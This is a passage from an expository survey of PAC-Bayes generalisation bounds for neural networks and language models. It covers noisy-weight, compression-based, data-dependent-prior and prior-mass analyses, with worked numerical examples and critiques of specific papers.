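4. Run gradient descent for 200,000 steps on the noisy network's training loss plus the square-root penalty. This adjusts the posterior's centre, its variances and λ.
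5. Estimate the noisy network's training error from 150,000 random draws of the weights, then compute the kl form of the bound.

Because λ is part of the prior, it should not depend on the data. Dziugaite and Roy therefore prove the bound for a list of values at once and round λ to one of them. This adds only about 12 nats.

For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the KL divergence is 5,144 nats, or 0.094 per example. The noise raises the training error from 0.1% to 2.8%, and the kl form gives a bound of 16.1%, while the square-root form would give 24%. If the same noise had caused no training errors, the bound would have been 9%. Narrower noise would cause fewer errors but increase the divergence. The largest network has five times as many weights (2.4 million), but its divergence is only 8,558 nats and its bound is 22.3%.

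None of the impossibility proofs applies to Dziugaite and Roy's bound. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorems concern bounds converted to apply to a single network, and Dziugaite and Roy do not convert theirs. Haghifam and colleagues' theorem assumes noise of equal width in every direction, but Dziugaite and Roy give each weight its own noise width. Livni and Moran choose the data distribution to defeat the algorithm, whereas Dziugaite and Roy use handwritten digits, which were not chosen for that purpose.

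Being able to move the posterior's centre may also matter, as it did for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier. On MNIST the centre moved only a little compared with the width of the noise, and the trained weights stayed well inside the central region that holds 1% of the posterior's probability. With random labels, the centre moved considerably and the bound was still vacuous.

The bound does not apply to the trained network itself. Dziugaite and Roy left it to future work to bound the error of the network at the posterior's centre.

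### How a short code gives a small divergence

A second approach avoids noise by compressing the network. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, start from a code fixed before the data arrive, which translates strings of bits into networks. If a network's code is L bits long, they give it a prior probability proportional to

r(L) · 2^(−L),

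where r is any probability distribution over code lengths. There are at most 2^L strings of length L, so these values sum to at most 1 over all networks. Rescaling them to sum to exactly 1 can only increase them. The posterior is a point mass on the compressed network, so

KL(Q‖P) ≤ L ln 2 + ln(1/r(L)).

The second term is small: 50 nats if r gives equal probability to every length up to 2^72 bits. A network that compresses to one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, then has a divergence of at most about 5,730 nats. With 60,000 examples and no training errors, the kl form gives a bound of 9.1% on the error rate.

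Zhou and colleagues compress a network by setting most of its weights to zero and rounding the rest to a few shared values. The code for the compressed network records which weights remain and which value each one takes. Small changes to the remaining weights barely affect a trained network, so many different codes describe almost the same classifier. They add Gaussian noise to these weights, which reduces the divergence further, but the bound then covers a randomised version of the compressed network.

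"Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale" (Zhou et al., 2019) gave the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Non-vacuous is a weak standard here, because it only requires a bound below the 99.9% error of random guessing. If the model makes no training errors, the bound meets this standard as long as the KL divergence between posterior and prior is below ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, per training example. A model compressed to about 1.6 megabytes would be small enough.

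Later work found shorter codes. *Bound to Disagree* reports that Lotfi and colleagues (2022) trained networks within a low-dimensional subspace of the weights, then quantised the result. A fixed random matrix can map a short vector to changes in all the weights, so the code needs to store only the short vector. They used Solomonoff's universal prior, which favours networks with short descriptions in a fixed programming language.

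Compression also avoids the lower limit for type B conversions. For a network with a true error of 1%, that limit is 4.6 nats per example, whereas the one-kilobyte code uses only 0.1. A network with such a short code cannot have memorised its training examples as the linear classifier did. Zhou and colleagues found in practice that, for a fixed compression method, networks that overfit more needed longer codes.

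This argument applies only to the compressed network. The original network may still contain memorised details that compression removes, so extending the bound to it would require further evidence.

### Training the prior on part of the data

A prior centred on random starting weights has to cover everything that training changes. To avoid this, split the m examples into a first part of m₀ and a second part with the rest. Train a network on the first part and centre the prior on its weights. Then continue training to obtain the posterior, and evaluate the bound on the second part only:

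kl(ê₂(Q) ‖ e(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2(m − m₀)/δ)) / (m − m₀ − 1),

where ê₂ is the error on the second part. The posterior may depend on all the data, but the prior may not depend on the second part. A larger first part usually brings the prior closer to the posterior, but it leaves fewer examples for evaluating the bound.

Dziugaite and colleagues showed in 2021 that choosing the prior using part of the training sample can turn a vacuous bound into an informative one, even when the vacuous bound uses the best prior that ignores the sample. One example is learning thresholds, the problem studied by Livni and Moran.

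*Bound to Disagree* uses an implementation by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021), which first trains an ordinary network on part of the data, then adds Gaussian noise to the weights and trains the centre and widths of the resulting distribution. With the prior trained on 20% of the MNIST training images, the average divergence was only 4.7 nats, about a thousandth of Dziugaite and Roy's. On CIFAR-10, the divergence was 1.6 nats for a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights and a prior trained on 60% or 70% of the training images.

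With such small divergences, the bound is close to a held-out test of the prior. These bounds also avoid the problem in the linear example, because a few nats over thousands of evaluation images are too few to encode a memorised detail from each image. Training the prior on part of the data is not enough by itself, since the type B limit also holds for such priors. The posterior must also learn very little from the second part. The guarantee again covers the randomised network, not the deterministic network at its centre.

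### Guarantees for the original network

*Bound to Disagree* extends these results to an unmodified network. It adds a surrogate's error bound to a bound on how often the surrogate and the network disagree, measured on fresh unlabelled inputs. The proof for type A bounds does not apply because it counts the change in error on S′, while this method measures disagreement only on fresh data.

For the same networks, a norm-based bound limited the error to about 300 million per cent on MNIST and 4 × 10²¹ per cent on CIFAR-10. The surrogate bounds of 3.5% and 28% are much tighter, but the step from surrogate to original loosens them considerably. An image that the original classifies correctly and the surrogate does not is counted twice, once as a surrogate error and once as a disagreement. On CIFAR-10 the randomised surrogate errs on 11.3% of test images and the original on 5.8%, so they disagree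 on at least 5.5%. Even with unlimited data, the method could not give a bound much below 17% with this surrogate.

The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 is even less accurate. Its trainable part is only about 30 bytes, and it improved little, if at all, on the network trained on half of the data. The tightest bounds, 1.8% for MNIST and 17.4% for CIFAR-10, came from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the examples and tested on the rest.

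The same method works for text classifiers. *Bound to Disagree* fine-tuned two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and trained surrogates to imitate them. It compared the models with their surrogates on nearly three million reviews, without using the labels. On a loss with a maximum of 0.18, DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a slightly lower test loss, 0.010, but a bound of 0.152, close to the maximum.

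A few deterministic bounds need no extra data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) cites Biggs and Guedj (2022), who obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for a special class of deterministic networks with one hidden layer. The lower limits do not rule out this result, because they apply only if the trained network fails on a second dataset that is as likely as the training set, and nobody has shown that these networks do.

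### Language models

Bounds for large language models have mostly relied on compression. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* points out that Lotfi and colleagues' 2024 bound for LLaMA2 applies to a version with weights quantised to 2 bits, not to the original model. A bound for text prediction can be non-vacuous and still very loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, whose measured loss is 7.37 bits. Guessing uniformly from the vocabulary gives 15.62 bits. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits and is vacuous.

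Zhu and colleagues studied fine-tuning in which a model attempts problems and an automatic checker rewards correct answers. They start from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights. Because the starting model is fixed, the code only has to describe the update made during fine-tuning. They make this update short in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a "teacher" with a large update to make it as accurate as possible.
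2. Train a "student" to imitate the teacher, using an update built from fixed random matrices. Only a few coefficients for combining these matrices need to be stored.
3. Round each coefficient to one of five values, which takes about 2.3 bits.

The teacher's size does not affect the bound because the posterior is a point mass on the student, and a PAC-Bayes bound holds no matter how one finds the posterior.

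The model also chooses its words at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Zhu and colleagues treat these random choices as separate noise with a fixed distribution. Given the prompt, the noise and the weights, the answer is then fully determined. If the code has L bits and the student gives k answers to each of m prompts, its true accuracy is, with probability 1 − δ, at least its measured accuracy minus

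(1 + 1/√k) · √((L ln 2 + 2 ln L + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

Zhu and colleagues applied this to mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using 439,000 to 2.5 million prompts for each. In the first three areas, the main penalty for code length is 7 to 8 percentage points. For the 456,000 mathematics prompts, this corresponds to a code of about one kilobyte, or 0.01 nats per prompt. They estimated the student's accuracy from a random sample of 4,096 training prompts, which adds another 2.2 points to the penalty.

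The guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 points above the starting model's, so the bound shows that the student learned something from fine-tuning that carries over to new problems. The bound does not apply to the teacher, which is more accurate; the student keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Training the small update directly instead of by distillation lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average, and an ordinary low-rank update to the same model gave vacuous bounds.

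Zhu and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only if new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. The starting model must also be independent of the sample, because it is part of the prior. Many of the prompts come from public collections. If Qwen3.5-4B's original training included them, the proof no longer applies, and the student could score better on these prompts than on new ones.

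### Prompts

Optimising a prompt leaves a language model's weights unchanged, so the bound only has to cover the prompt. The probability that a second model assigns to each prompt can serve as the prior, so a more probable prompt has a smaller divergence. According to Madras and colleagues, Akinwande and colleagues used this method in 2023 to obtain bounds within a few percentage points of the test error for image classification, but they had thousands of examples.

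Madras and colleagues wanted a bound that works with a few hundred training examples. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments contained hate speech. To shape the prior, they gave the model a short description of the task, which made relevant prompts more probable. An automatic search for the prompt with the lowest bound then found "Is this hate speech?", whose divergence from the prior was only 17.4 nats. Its training error was 13.1%, and the bound on its error on new data was 46.8%, with 90% confidence.

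Searching for training accuracy alone produced a much longer prompt that listed race, religion and other grounds for hatred. Its training error was lower, at 8.7%, but its divergence was 83 nats and its bound was vacuous. The longer prompt also had a higher test error, 14.1% against 11.2%, although the difference is within the margin of error.

The printed bound of 46.8% is looser than necessary because it comes from a formula weaker than the kl form. The figure is consistent with a sample of about 250 comments. With the same numbers, the kl form would give 31%. Madras and colleagues also mention a sample of 160, for which their formula would give 61% and the kl form 37%.

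Unlike most of the other bounds, this one covers the exact predictor people would use. The impossibility proofs do not apply, because a prompt with a divergence of 17 nats is too short to contain memorised details of hundreds of comments. However, the bound holds only if Gemini was not trained on these comments, which come from a dataset published in 2022.

### Choosing the cheapest description of the same network

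Dziugaite and Roy suspected that their bounds were too high because many sets of weights compute the same function. In a ReLU network, we can multiply the weights into a hidden unit by any positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number without changing the output. For example, 0.1·max(10x, 0) is the same function as max(x, 0). But with a prior of variance 1 centred at zero, the weights 10 and 0.1 contribute about 50 nats to the distance term of the KL divergence, while 1 and 1 contribute 1 nat.

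Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, search for the rescaling with the smallest divergence. The search is valid even though it uses the trained weights, because the PAC-Bayes inequality holds for all posteriors at once and a rescaled posterior makes the same predictions. For a Gaussian prior centred at zero, they prove that the best rescaling is unique and that adjusting one hidden unit at a time converges to it.

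They tested the method on MNIST networks with up to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million. The divergence typically fell to a quarter and the bound to about half, as expected when the bound depends on the square root of the divergence. Some bounds that had been vacuous fell below 1. The method still covers a randomised network, so it avoids the lower limits in the same way as Dziugaite and Roy's. The convergence proof does not cover their prior, which is centred on the random starting weights.

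Rouchouse and colleagues also prove that we can ignore any information in the weights that doesn't affect the predictions. This follows from the data-processing inequality: applying the same function to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them. If a shorter description of the weights still determines the network's output, we can use the divergence between the distributions of these descriptions in the bound. This divergence is usually too difficult to compute exactly, so they use the divergence under the best rescaling as an upper limit.

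### A bound based on a Dirichlet process

Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, also uses the data-processing inequality and reports much lower figures for large networks, but the proof contains an error. For an MNIST network with 390,000 weights and a test error of 1.0%, it reports 9.4%, which is therefore not a valid bound, compared with 288% for a bound based on noise in the weights. The method sets no data aside, and its penalty does not depend on network size.

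The prior is a Dirichlet process, a distribution over possible data distributions. To draw a network from the prior, one draws a random data distribution and trains on it. To draw a network from the posterior, one first updates the Dirichlet process with the training examples. A data distribution drawn from the updated process consists mostly of randomly reweighted training examples, with a few synthetic ones. Therefore, even if the theorem were correct, it would cover a network retrained on random versions of the data, not the network that ordinary training produced.

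Vashishtha correctly uses the data-processing inequality to show that the divergence between the two distributions over networks is at most the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes. To calculate the second divergence, Vashishtha divides the input space into 256 cells and compares only the probability in each cell. By the same inequality, the result is at most the divergence between the Dirichlet processes, so it may be far smaller than the divergence between the distributions over networks, which the PAC-Bayes bound requires. Discarding information is valid only if what remains determines the predictor, and the probabilities of 256 cells do not determine a trained network.

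We can see the problem by using just one cell, which Vashishtha's theorem allows. All the probability then falls into that cell under both Dirichlet processes, so the calculated divergence is zero. With 60,000 examples, the theorem would guarantee an error of at most 0.02% for any network that makes no training errors, including one that has memorised random labels.

The full divergence is infinite if the prior spreads its synthetic examples continuously over the input space. If we count every possible MNIST image as a separate cell, with 256 grey levels for each of its 784 pixels, Vashishtha's formula gives more than 4,300 nats per example.

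The comparison with 288% is also misleading. That bound uses a prior of variance 1 centred at zero and noise of the same width for every weight, which gives a divergence of about 990,000 nats. Dziugaite and Roy's method gave 8,558 nats for a network with six times as many weights. The 14% bound for ResNet-18 contradicts Vashishtha's further claim that bounds with a prior trained on part of the data exceed 100% for networks with over a million weights.

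In all six of Vashishtha's MNIST experiments, the reported bound is the training error plus 8.70 percentage points. This penalty corresponds to a divergence of about 900 nats and depends only on how the images are spread over the cells, so replacing all the digit labels with random ones would not change it. But a network that fits random labels for ten classes has a true error of 90%, so a valid divergence for such a network must be at least 2.3 nats per example, or about 138,000 nats in total.

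## How much prior mass a tight bound needs, and what that explains

A PAC-Bayes bound can be tight only if the prior gives enough probability to models that fit the training data well. Picard-Weibel and colleagues proved this for most PAC-Bayes bounds and calculated how much probability one of these bounds requires. They conclude that many of the well-known bounds for neural networks confirm that a network generalises but do not explain why.

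### The best bound depends only on training errors under the prior

Suppose we draw many models from the prior and record the training error of each, a number between 0 and 1. Picard-Weibel and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that, for a given m and δ, the lowest bound any posterior can reach depends only on the distribution of these errors. The architecture, the number of weights and the data affect this lowest bound only through that distribution.

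The theorem covers bounds that depend on the posterior only through its average training error and its divergence from the prior. The kl and square-root forms are both of this type, while bounds that also use the variance of the loss are not. To see why it holds, group the models by training error. The KL divergence then splits into two parts:

KL(Q‖P) = (divergence between the distributions of training error under Q and P) + (average divergence within the groups).

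The second part measures how differently Q and P spread their probability among models with the same training error. We can remove it by making Q proportional to P within each such group, which leaves the average training error unchanged. The remaining divergence is never larger than the original, by the data-processing inequality. The best posterior therefore reweights models only by their training error.

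If a prior produces the same distribution of training errors on real labels as on random ones, its best bound is therefore the same for both. An informative bound requires a prior under which low training error is more likely on real labels than on random ones.

The theorem also helps explain why Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that KL divergence did not grow with network size, a result that had puzzled them. For the best posterior, the divergence compares two distributions of a single number, however many weights the network has. Their priors came from training on part of the data, and larger networks did better on the rest, so forming the posterior required moving less probability. This explains the small divergence but not why larger networks generalise better.

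### An example with two classifiers

Picard-Weibel and colleagues work with a bound by Catoni, which is simpler than the kl form. For any λ > 0 fixed in advance,

e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + λ(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) + 1/(8λm).

With the best λ, the penalty equals √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)), which is the square-root form with a smaller logarithmic term.

One example has 500 training examples and two classifiers, one that makes no training errors and one that is wrong half the time. The prior gives each a probability of 1/2, so its average training error is 25%. With λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the best posterior has a bound of 6.2%. If the prior instead puts all its probability on a single classifier with a training error of 10%, the average is lower but the bound rises to 15.5%. The prior's average training error is therefore a poor guide to the bound, which depends mainly on how much prior probability lies on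 classifiers with training errors near the lowest.

Catoni's bound is loose here. The perfect classifier has a divergence of only ln 2, and Maurer's version of the kl form gives it a bound of 1.5%.

### The mass needed to certify 1.5% error on MNIST

Suppose the models with no training errors have a total prior probability of p. If we restrict the prior to these models, the resulting posterior has a divergence of ln(1/p). Setting Catoni's bound equal to a target G then gives p = exp(−2G²m)/δ. Picard-Weibel and colleagues' Theorem 3 shows that no other posterior can manage with much less. For any α between 0 and 1, a bound of G requires the prior to put a mass of at least

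α · exp(−2G²m)/δ

on models with a training error of at most G/(1 − α). If G is below √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), no prior is good enough. For 60,000 examples and δ = 0.035, that limit is 0.53%.

With the same m and δ, a target of 1.5% and α = 0.1, the prior must put more than 5.3 × 10^(−12) of its mass on models with a training error below 1.67% (the paper prints 1.65%). A numerical search by Picard-Weibel and colleagues suggests a stricter requirement, with 5.3 × 10^(−11) of the prior's mass on models with a training error below 1%.

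To judge whether such a tiny mass is hard to reach, they estimate how much several uninformed priors would supply. Most of these priors encode how to divide the images into clusters that each contain a single digit, but not which digit, so they label each cluster at random. The table lists these estimates next to the best bounds each prior allows, calculated from the two formulas.

| Prior | Mass on low training errors | Best bound, Catoni | Best bound, kl form |
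|---|---|---|---|
| Ten correct classes, names shuffled | 2.8 × 10^(−7) | 1.2% | 0.04% |
| 20 clusters labelled at random | 2 × 10^(−20) | 2.0% | 0.09% |
| 100 clusters labelled at random | 5 × 10^(−96) | 4.4% | 0.40% |
| 400 clusters labelled at random | 2 × 10^(−378) | 8.8% | 1.54% |
| Every image labelled at random | below 10^(−50,000) | vacuous | vacuous |

Under Catoni's bound, only the prior with all ten classes already built in reaches 1.5%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues consider this a far from negligible demand. They acknowledge that tighter bounds would need less mass, but do not say how much less. With zero training error, the kl form gives a bound of 1.5% at a divergence of 897 nats, so a mass of about 10^(−390) is enough. A prior that labels 389 clusters at random would meet the target, compared with 10 clusters under Catoni's bound. The general point still holds, since labelling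 every image at random fails completely under either bound, but the figure of 5.3 × 10^(−12) reflects the looseness of Catoni's bound more than a limit of PAC-Bayes.

### A condition that applies to real data

Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier and Livni and Moran's thresholds prove that a bound can fail on some learning problem, but we can't conclude anything definite about handwritten digits from either example. The prior-mass condition holds for every dataset, so we can apply it to a particular network and learn something about its prior.

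Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 result is a good test because they centred the prior on random starting weights, which contain no information about digits. Their posterior had a divergence of 5,144 nats from the prior and an average training error of 2.8%, so at least half of its probability must lie on networks with a training error below 5.6%. By the data-processing inequality, the prior gives such networks a mass of at least about 10^(−4,500). If we labelled the 55,000 images by flipping coins, the probability of an error this low would be about 10^(−11,400). Networks with weights near a random starting point therefore fit these digits far more often than chance would allow.

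But the condition concerns the best posterior, which may be very different from the one a learner produces. For thresholds on evenly spread inputs, a uniform prior puts about 2% of its mass on cut-offs with an error below 1%, however many possible inputs there are. So a tight bound exists, but for a learner that returns a single cut-off, the divergence grows without limit as the number of possible inputs increases. For the linear classifier, a prior concentrated on the noise-free weights fully meets the condition, but the bound still does not cover the trained classifier. Only constructions like these show that a bound can fail when good models have plenty of prior mass.

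### Comparison with held-out bounds

The easiest way to give good models more mass is to train the prior on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared 14 published bounds of this kind with a simpler held-out bound, which tests the single model at the centre of the prior on the remaining examples. The held-out bound was tighter in 13 cases. The table gives five of them, all with 96.5% confidence.

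| Dataset | PAC-Bayes bound | Held-out bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 14.0% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Electricity | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior trained on 70% | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.9% |

Electricity is the one exception. The held-out bound has the further advantage that it covers a fixed network, so it needs no derandomisation.

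These results led Picard-Weibel and colleagues to write that PAC-Bayes "witnesses generalisation rather than providing insight". For the bound to be tight, the network trained on the first part of the data must already do well on the second part. A theory of generalisation should explain that success, but the bound takes it as an input. The priors also have to be narrow, which leaves little to learn in the step the theorem covers.

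This is a strong argument against treating such bounds as explanations, though they can still be valid guarantees. The argument does not apply to priors chosen without using any of the data.

### When holding data out is costly

A held-out bound requires holding back examples from training, which matters little with 60,000 images but a great deal with 30. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) tested whether PAC-Bayes gives tighter bounds than held-out data when examples are scarce. They generated simple classification tasks with one-dimensional inputs and 30 or 60 examples each. They trained neural networks on 80,000 tasks to choose the prior and posterior that minimise the expected PAC-Bayes bound, trained a separate learner to suit the held-out bounds, and compared the results on 1,024 new tasks.

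The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than the Chernoff bound, a common held-out bound based on the same kl function. They were looser than the binomial tail bound, which uses the exact distribution of the number of test errors. However, the learner evaluated with the held-out bounds made about twice as many errors on new data when it trained on 40% of the examples as the PAC-Bayes learner did when it used 40% for its prior.

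In one task with 30 examples, both methods set aside 18 for evaluation:

| Method | Bound on error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out, binomial tail | 20% | 8.7% |
| Held-out, Chernoff | 24% | 8.7% |
| PAC-Bayes | 22% | 4.5% |

The better method depends on whether one needs the lowest error bound or the most accurate classifier. PAC-Bayes can use all 30 examples for learning because its inequality holds for every posterior. This is an advantage here over a held-out test, which requires keeping some examples out of training.

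Foong and colleagues also traced part of the remaining looseness to the proof technique. If the posterior equals the prior, the PAC-Bayes theorem becomes a held-out test bound, and the best result it can give is the Chernoff bound. The Chernoff and binomial bounds agree when there are no test errors, but the task above had one error in 18, which accounts for the difference between 24% and 20%. Whether some PAC-Bayes bound reduces to the binomial tail bound is an open problem. The experiments used only artificial tasks with one input coordinate, so they don't show what happens on small real datasets.

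### Priors that express a hypothesis

A prior can also encode a reason to expect generalisation. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) uses a prior that favours networks with short descriptions, and argues that compressibility alone is enough to explain many generalisation properties of neural networks. The argument has some force because the hypothesis behind the prior could have been wrong. If networks trained on real images had needed long descriptions, the bounds would have been vacuous.

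Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that these bounds reflect a real insight, but credit it to the compression hypothesis rather than to PAC-Bayes. On their view, the theorem converts prior mass into a guarantee, and something else has to explain why good models have that mass. This distinction is fair, though PAC-Bayes is still useful for testing such hypotheses.

Zhang and Louis object more specifically that the compression bounds are tight mainly because they start from a large training error, so they measure the quality of the compression more than how the original network generalises. They split the bounds into training error and divergence and measured both as the sample grew. The compressed network's training error was large and rose towards its test error, while the divergence stayed almost constant.

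The penalty per example still falls as m grows, so the constant divergence is not a fault in itself. A network with a short code also cannot fit random labels, so its training error on them would be high, and its bound would correctly be high too. But the objection is still partly valid, because the original network reaches nearly zero training error, and a bound on a less accurate compressed copy does not explain how the original avoids the copy's errors.

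The marginal-likelihood bound that Zhang and Louis prefer followed the test error of ResNet-50. It directly applies the prior-mass condition, since its divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that randomly drawn weights fit every training label.

This bound's success counts against another argument by Picard-Weibel and colleagues, that deep networks have no natural prior. They point out that the output of an infinitely wide network with random weights stops responding to the input when the network is very deep, which would make the bound loose or vacuous. But at the depths tested, random weights evidently still carry useful information. Zhang and Louis concede, though, that the bound may describe its infinitely wide approximation better than the trained network.

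In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the prior mass of the region around a trained network's weights by measuring how far the weights could move in random directions before the network's outputs changed noticeably. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated that a random initialisation would land in this region with a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000. Restricting the prior to this region would give a posterior with a KL divergence from the prior of about 830 million nats, or 27 for each of the model's 31 million weights.

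This number cannot replace p in the prior-mass condition because it covers only the region around one network, whereas p covers all good models. The method also tends to underestimate the region's size, because random directions rarely align with those in which it extends furthest.

The comparison between networks is more informative than the absolute number. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another to fit the same data while doing badly on a separate set of images. The second network occupied a smaller region. This is consistent with the hypothesis that networks which generalise well have more prior mass, but it comes from one pair of networks and does not show that more mass causes better generalisation.

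### What singular learning theory adds

The prior mass shrinks as we demand models closer to the best possible one. For many model classes, the mass of models within r of the lowest expected loss is roughly proportional to r^κ. Restricting the prior to these models gives a posterior whose divergence from the prior is about κ ln(1/r) nats, which is small when κ is small. Alquier uses a condition of this form to prove that PAC-Bayes bounds shrink with more data. Enough prior mass near the lowest loss is therefore sufficient for a good bound as well as necessary.

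For an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, κ is d/2. It can be much smaller when many parameter settings compute the same function. For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, each with a uniform prior between −1 and 1. If the excess loss is a² + b², both weights must be near zero for the loss to be small, and the prior probability of a loss below 0.000001 is about 0.0000008. If the loss is (ab)², only one weight needs to be near zero, and the probability is about 0.008, ten thousand times larger. Here κ is 1/2 instead of 1. Watanabe's singular learning theory provides a way to calculate κ, known there as the real log canonical threshold, for models of this kind.

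Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, turn this into a bound for finite samples. It covers the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior density of each model by exp(−ωm × training loss) for some ω > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior's average excess loss is at most

(A/m) · (κ ln m + ln(2/δ) + C),

where A and C do not depend on m. For ReLU networks, they show that κ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. If a network with 784 inputs, ten hidden units and one output is enough, κ is at most 3,931, even if the network in use has a hundred million weights.

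This would explain why unused parameters need not harm generalisation, but the numerical guarantee is weak. If outputs lie between −1 and 1 and there is no noise, the best choice of ω gives A = 128. For 60,000 examples, the bound on the average squared error is then about 92 even if we ignore C, but this error can never exceed 4. The bound falls below 4 only with about 1.8 million examples or more.

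C may also bring back the dependence on model size. Wang and Yang do not specify C for neural networks. In their other example, which reconstructs a matrix from two smaller factors, their bound on C grows faster than the number of parameters. The theorem also assumes that some network of the chosen architecture computes the true function exactly, and that the weights stay within fixed limits. It does not cover a network trained by gradient descent.

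Measurements on trained networks don't yet confirm a small κ either. When Scherlis and Belrose tightened their limit on how much the outputs could change, the region around Pythia 31M shrank at the rate expected for κ = d/2. They suspect this is because they measured changes in output instead of training loss, or because a Gaussian prior limits the flat directions.

### Label noise and the weight on the penalty

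Even if a good model has plenty of prior mass, a learner can fail to choose it. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, analysed a learner that picks the posterior with the smallest value of

m · H(ê(Q)) + β · KL(Q‖P),

where H(q) is the entropy of a coin with bias q and both terms are in bits. With β = 1, this corresponds to a form of Bayesian updating that estimates the noise level from the data.

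If some posterior within 10 bits of the prior has a true error of L, the learner's error for a fixed β up to 1 can still approach 1 − 2^(−H(L)/β) as the sample size m grows. When L is 10%, this is 27.7% at β = 1. Raising β to 5 lowers the worst case to 12.2%, but no fixed β lowers it to 10%. To guarantee an error of 10% in the limit, β has to grow with m, though more slowly than m/log m. The worst case is also at least 27.7% for a full Bayesian posterior with any fixed prior on the noise level.

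The example behind this result gives a tenth of the prior mass to a classifier with 10% error. The rest is spread over an infinite list of unrelated classifiers that each err on, for example, 27% of inputs. Each of these fits all m training labels by luck with probability 0.73^m, so the first to do so is typically about 1/0.73^m places down the list. Describing its position takes about 0.454 bits per training example, while describing the good classifier's errors takes 0.469, so at β = 1 the learner selects the classifier that fits by luck.

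The kl form is accurate here. The lucky classifier has no training errors and a divergence of 0.454 bits, or 0.315 nats, per example, so its bound settles at 1 − exp(−0.315), which is 27%. The bound stays constant because the true error is constant. With 1,000 examples, the good classifier already has a bound of about 15%, so a learner that minimised the kl bound would have chosen it.
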